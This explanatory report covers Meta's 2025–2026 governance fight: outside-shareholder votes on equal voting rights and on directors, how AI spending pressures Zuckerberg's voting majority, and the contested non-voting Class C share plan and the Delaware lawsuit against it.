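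The proposals on the pay vote, equal votes per share and reporting results by share class were the only shareholder proposals in 2026 that would have passed without Zuckerberg's votes. None of the other seven reached a third of the outside vote, and one on the company's use of H-1B work visas got less than 1%. Outside shareholders evidently chose among the proposals, and most supported the ones that would give them more say and more information.

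### Votes against directors

In 2025, Glass Lewis advised shareholders to withhold their votes from Peggy Alford, Marc Andreessen, Andrew Houston and Tony Xu. All four had served on the committee for pay, nominations and governance while the board failed to act on the 2024 recapitalization proposal, which most outside shareholders had supported. Glass Lewis said the committee should have taken steps to carry out the proposal. It did not recommend a vote against Zuckerberg.

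For directors, the estimate removes Zuckerberg's votes from the "for" side, since he presumably supported every nominee.

| Director | Outside support, 2025 | Outside support, 2026 | Known objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peggy Alford | 55% | 56% | Share structure, inaction on the 2024 vote, board diversity and disclosure |
| Marc Andreessen | 56% | 87% | Inaction on the 2024 vote, doubts about independence |
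| Andrew Houston | 69% | 71% | Inaction on the 2024 vote |
| Tony Xu | 69% | 72% | Inaction on the 2024 vote |
| John Elkann | 66% | 45% | Seats on other boards, attendance |
| Dana White | 99% | 72% | Attendance |
| Mark Zuckerberg | 77% | 79% | – |

The votes on Houston and Xu are the clearest measure of the protest, because Glass Lewis had only one objection to either of them. In 2025 shareholders withheld about 487.6 million votes from each. The two totals differed by only about 66,000, so the same investors were probably following the same advice or policy. The votes withheld from each director came to 31% of the outside total, while 82.5% of outside votes had supported equal voting rights. Most investors who want the structure to change are therefore still willing to re-elect directors who have left it in place.

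Alford had long been the main target. By Meta's count, her support among outside shareholders fell from about 90% in 2020 to 58% in 2023. That year AllianceBernstein (AB) withheld its votes from Andreessen and from Alford, who by then chaired the committee. AB's *Meta Platforms, Inc* (2023) cites unequal voting rights and a mismatch between Zuckerberg's pay and the company's performance as reasons. Glass Lewis estimated that 48.1% of unaffiliated votes went against Alford in 2024. If it made the same error as in its estimate for the recapitalization proposal, the true figure was nearer 59%, and she lost the outside vote.

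Andreessen's 31-point gain in 2026 suggests that not every result reflects shareholders' views on the share structure. The structure had not changed, and Houston and Xu gained only two or three points.

Elkann, the only nominee to lose the outside vote in 2026, lost it for a different reason. He and White each attended at least 70% of meetings in 2025 but missed the usual 75% standard, which Meta blamed on unavoidable conflicts. Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, withheld its vote from Elkann over attendance, according to Universal Asset Owners' *UAO Daily Brief* (2026). Some investors may already have thought him too busy. In 2025 Glass Lewis noted that he sat on four public company boards and held executive posts at three of the companies, but it did not oppose him, because those three were linked by ownership. White had almost unanimous support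 in 2025, so attendance probably explains most of his drop in 2026 as well.

Both men kept their seats. Elkann's official result was 82.7%.

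## How did AI spending and non-voting shares change the dispute?

NorthStar made AI spending part of its case for equal votes in April 2026, eleven years after its first proposal. By then Meta was looking for outside money to pay for AI, and Zuckerberg would not accept a large share sale that reduced his voting power. In October 2026 he and the board chose non-voting Class C shares. Outside shareholders had no say in the decision, and some of them sued. Meta has agreed not to issue any Class C shares until a Delaware court rules, and the trial is due in April 2027.

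### When AI spending entered the argument

Investors objected to the spending before the proponents did. Meta's shares fell sharply at the end of October 2025. In its April 2026 rebuttal, NorthStar Asset Management cited a CNBC report of 30 October and attributed the fall to "concerns over uncontrolled AI spending and a lagging competitive position". The proponents had not used this argument at the 2025 meeting. Glass Lewis's summary of that year's proposal lists scandals and an antitrust finding, but not AI spending.

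NorthStar cited the AI spending alongside the losses at Reality Labs, about $19 billion in 2025 alone, and questioned whether anyone independent of Zuckerberg was checking decisions of that size. It did not argue that AI was a bad investment. Its complaint about oversight is narrower than the earlier ones about privacy or child safety, and closer to the purpose of shareholder votes, since the money being spent is the shareholders'.

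When shareholders asked about Meta's use of cash at the annual meeting on 27 May 2026, finance chief Susan Li said AI investment was the company's highest priority for its capital, Barchart (2026) reported. Meta had bought back no shares in the previous two quarters, although it still had authority to buy $25 billion worth. Li also said Meta had no current plan for a stock split. Five months later, Meta announced a dividend of Class C shares that it compared to a two-for-one split.

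Shareholders did not yet know how much money Meta expected to need. That same month, management gave the board forecasts that the company would have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, starting as early as fall 2026. *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta made the forecasts public in a securities filing in October.

Estimated support for equal votes among outside shareholders rose by almost three percentage points in 2026. Worry about AI spending and the child safety verdicts in March may both have contributed, but the vote totals don't show how much of the increase came from either.

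### How shareholders voted on AI

Proposals about AI itself have done much worse than the proposal for equal votes. In 2026 a request for a report on how Meta oversees the use of data in AI got about 10% of the official vote, according to the preliminary count in Barchart. That is roughly 32% of the outside vote, if turnout was similar to that for the equal-votes proposal and Zuckerberg opposed both. The other proposals on company policy that year got at most about 7% of the official vote, or 23% of the outside vote.

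The request was for a report on data and would not have limited spending, so an investor could easily think Meta was spending too much and still see no use in the report. The gap therefore doesn't mean that most investors were happy with the AI budget.

### Why paying for AI threatens Zuckerberg's majority

Meta has long paid employees partly in Class A shares, and every new Class A share adds a vote that Zuckerberg doesn't hold. Buybacks remove Class A votes, and they helped raise his voting power from 53.7% in 2013 to 60.6% in 2026, according to *Zuckerberg told Meta directors he might leave California* (Gerut, 2026).

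AI now takes the cash that used to pay for buybacks. Gerut gives these figures:

- Meta bought back $26.3 billion of Class A stock in 2025 but none in the four quarters to September 2026.
- Stock-based pay came to $21 billion in the first nine months of 2026.
- Capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was $34.9 billion, more than half of the quarter's $64.6 billion in revenue.
- Free cash flow, the cash left after that spending, was minus $2.1 billion, compared with $10.6 billion a year earlier.
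- Meta forecast capital spending of $135 billion to $140 billion for the whole of 2026.

According to an estimate in the October filing, Meta could have sold about $700 billion of new stock before Zuckerberg lost his majority. He has about 3.42 billion of the 5.64 billion votes, so his share would fall to half if Meta issued another 1.2 billion Class A shares. At $580.60 a share, a reference price in the Class C agreement, those shares would bring in about $694 billion, close to the filing's estimate.

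A share sale therefore did not immediately threaten Zuckerberg's majority. Even $700 billion would cover about five years of capital spending at the 2026 rate. But his votes elect the board, and he told the directors negotiating with him, Rijo reports, that he would not support any significant stock sale that reduced his voting power.

Zuckerberg might also have had to sell some of his own shares to pay a one-time 5% tax on billionaires' wealth under Proposition 40, which California was to vote on in November 2026. Meta said in a filing that selling enough stock to pay the tax could cut his voting power to about 53% (Dina, 2026, *Zuckerberg would be ‘paying to serve’ under wealth tax, Meta says*). Meta could then have raised only about $170 billion by issuing Class A stock before he lost his majority, which might not have covered its forecast needs.

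The table shows how different sales would affect his votes if Meta had only Class A and Class B shares. It uses the same $580.60 price and leaves out buybacks and stock-based pay.

| Event | Zuckerberg's share of the votes |
|---|---|
| No sales | 60.6% |
| Zuckerberg sells a tenth of his stake | 57.7% |
| Meta sells $300 billion of new stock | 55.5% |
| Both of these sales | 52.6% |
| Meta sells $700 billion of new stock | 49.9% |

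If the stock sold in these examples were Class C, he would keep 60.6% every time.

### The first Class C plan

Facebook had already proposed a class of non-voting shares in 2016. More than 70% of the disinterested shares voted against the plan, according to Libbey (2026) in *Zuckerberg doesn't believe in delegation. His shareholders don't get a vote*. It passed on Zuckerberg's votes. Shareholders sued, and Facebook dropped the plan in September 2017, five days before the trial, so the court never decided whether it was fair.

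Google's founders had more success with a similar plan. They proposed non-voting shares in 2012, and more than 85% of the Class A votes cast were against the proposal. Shareholders also sued, but Google settled in 2013 by agreeing to extra governance protections and to possible compensation if the new shares traded at a discount. It issued the shares in April 2014. Libbey compares the two cases to show how differently such lawsuits can end.

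Both companies asked their shareholders to vote, which left a public record of how many outside holders objected, but there is no such record for Meta's 2026 plan.

### How Zuckerberg and the directors reached a deal

Three directors negotiated for Meta as a special committee: Robert Kimmitt, the lead independent director; Tony Xu, the chief executive of the delivery company DoorDash; and Charlie Songhurst, a former Microsoft executive. Xu disclosed that he was a personal friend of Zuckerberg but said this would not affect his judgment. The committee met 33 times over eight months.

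On 8 July Zuckerberg told Kimmitt that the wealth tax could force him to sell shares, and noted that he had taken a salary of $1 since 2013. On 3 August his lawyers asked for a pay package like those other founders had recently received.

That month he also asked for 20 non-voting Class C shares for every existing share, according to *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026). With that many Class C shares and no limit on selling them, he could have kept 60.6% of the votes while owning about 0.6% of the company. The committee called the request "excessive" and offered a smaller Class C dividend, just large enough to cover his tax bill and payable only if the tax passed.

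The independent directors also tried to negotiate a sunset on Zuckerberg's extra votes. Libbey reports that he refused. That spring, the board had told shareholders that changing the share structure was unnecessary. The directors may have raised a sunset mainly as a bargaining position, but they evidently considered it a reasonable request. A sunset is also close to what NorthStar wants.

The talks grew so tense that the committee discussed resigning. At a board dinner on 9 September, Zuckerberg said he would list his Palo Alto home for sale on 13 September. He had warned the committee that employees would notice the listing and talk about it. The two sides agreed on terms on 14 September.

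Seven holding companies connected to Zuckerberg approved the plan by written consent on 20 October, according to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026). They owned 315.8 million Class B shares with 56.1% of the votes, enough to approve it without the rest of his holdings. Meta held no meeting and asked no other shareholder to vote. It announced the plan the next day.

The same consent changed Meta's 2025 equity incentive plan so that the company could pay employees in Class C stock. Shareholders had voted on the original plan at the 2025 annual meeting, but they had no vote on this change.

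### What the agreement lets Zuckerberg do

Every shareholder would get a dividend of one Class C share for each Class A or Class B share. Each shareholder would own the same percentage of the company as before, but half of that stake would be in shares without votes.

Zuckerberg could sell 20% of his Class C shares at once. That sale would reduce his total stake by a tenth, from about 13.4% of Meta to about 12%, without reducing his votes. If he sold an equal stake in Class B shares instead, he would lose almost three percentage points of voting power.

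According to Gerut, the other 80% of Zuckerberg's Class C shares are "stapled" to his voting shares, so he could sell one only if he also sold or converted a voting share. Dina reports instead that these shares are released at 2.5% a quarter while Zuckerberg remains in charge. Both could be correct if the agreement removes the staple gradually. At 2.5% of his Class C shares a quarter, that would take eight years, and he promised to live in California or wherever Meta is based for the same length of time while he leads the company.

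If that reading is right, he could eventually sell all the Class C shares from this dividend and keep about 61% of the votes while owning less than 7% of the company. Under the existing two-class structure, he cannot keep a majority of the votes with such a small stake.

Shareholders would receive another Class C dividend each time Meta's share price doubled from $580.60, provided that returns averaged at least 10% a year. Each dividend would give Zuckerberg more non-voting stock, though outside shareholders' stock would also have risen in value by then.

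### Why Meta says it needs the shares

Meta wants a non-voting stock that it can use to raise capital, pay employees and buy companies without reducing the voting power of existing Class A and Class B holders. This would protect outside shareholders' votes as well as Zuckerberg's, but he would gain much more because outside shareholders hold a minority of the votes either way.

The committee also wanted to act before rivals used up the money available from investors. It named Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that had raised large sums or were expected to, according to Rijo. The committee found that Meta had enough capital for its current needs, but management wanted Class C stock ready as early as the end of 2026.

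The board's reason for giving the first non-voting Class C shares to existing shareholders as a dividend is that this would put a large number on the market at once. Investors could then trade them easily, which should keep their price close to that of Class A. A small new class might trade at a discount and raise less money.

Zuckerberg's right to sell needs a separate justification. Meta says it gives him no stock awards because his stake already aligns his interests with other shareholders', and argues that this saves the company a large expense. With a wealth tax to pay and no ordinary salary, he "would effectively be paying to serve". This argument depends heavily on the tax. It also seems odd to rely on his stake as an incentive while making it easier for him to reduce it.

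### What the shareholders' lawsuit claims

On 27 October two funds of the Steamfitters Local 449 union and two individual investors sued on behalf of Class A holders in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears disputes over how companies are run. They asked the court to block the plan. They accuse Zuckerberg of breaching his duties as controlling shareholder and all twelve directors of approving unfair terms.

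The plaintiffs argue that the committee was not independent of Zuckerberg. They cite Xu's friendship with him and the $2 million or more that Xu gave to a political committee opposing the wealth tax. They also claim that Zuckerberg "bullied" the committee by threatening to leave California and to block any new voting shares for Meta's plans. They estimate that he could immediately sell about $23.8 billion of Class C stock.

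The plaintiffs call Zuckerberg's threat to move empty, Dina reports, because the tax applied to anyone who lived in California on 1 January 2026, so he would have owed it even if he had moved in September. The directors may still have feared the effect on the company if its chief executive left the state, but the plaintiffs have good reason to ask why the directors gave him so much to stay.

Meta replied that its directors had unanimously approved the plan on the recommendation of a committee of independent directors. It promised to "vigorously defend against these claims", according to *April Delaware Trial Will Decide Whether Meta Can Shield Zuckerberg's Voting Power* (Scott, 2026).

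The record of the talks gives both sides some support. The committee rejected Zuckerberg's opening request and negotiated him down from 20 shares to one, which suggests real bargaining. But it did not get the sunset, and he could veto the alternative of selling more voting shares.

### The tax fails and Meta pauses the plan

California's voters rejected the wealth tax on 3 November. Libbey points out that the agreement stayed in force because the dividend did not depend on the result. If Zuckerberg had accepted the committee's August offer, he would have received no Class C shares under it.

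Meta wanted a full trial before 19 January 2027, the day its new charter takes effect. The court refused and scheduled a hearing in early January on whether to halt the plan temporarily, according to Law360's *Meta Share Plan Fight Gets January Injunction Hearing*. The same court had recently blocked a stock restructuring meant to preserve the founders' control of Cloudflare, an internet services company. Cloudflare is seeking an immediate review of the decision, Law360's *Catching Up With Delaware's Chancery Court* reports. The ruling shows that the court is willing to stop such a plan before it takes effect, though the facts at Meta may differ.

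By 18 November Meta had agreed not to issue Class C shares during the litigation. The court has combined ten shareholder lawsuits into one case and will hold the trial in April 2027. According to Dobler's *Meta setzt die Ausgabe der C-Aktien während der Klagen aus* (2026), the new charter will still take effect on 19 January, so Class C will exist with no shares issued.

The Chinese financial site 中财网 reported on 1 December, in *Meta无投票权股息计划突遭暂停 诉讼或拖累AI资本运作* (2026), that Zuckerberg has also waived a deadline in the agreement for paying the dividend. Until the court rules, Meta cannot use Class C stock to pay for AI. It can still sell Class A shares, but each sale would reduce Zuckerberg's voting power.
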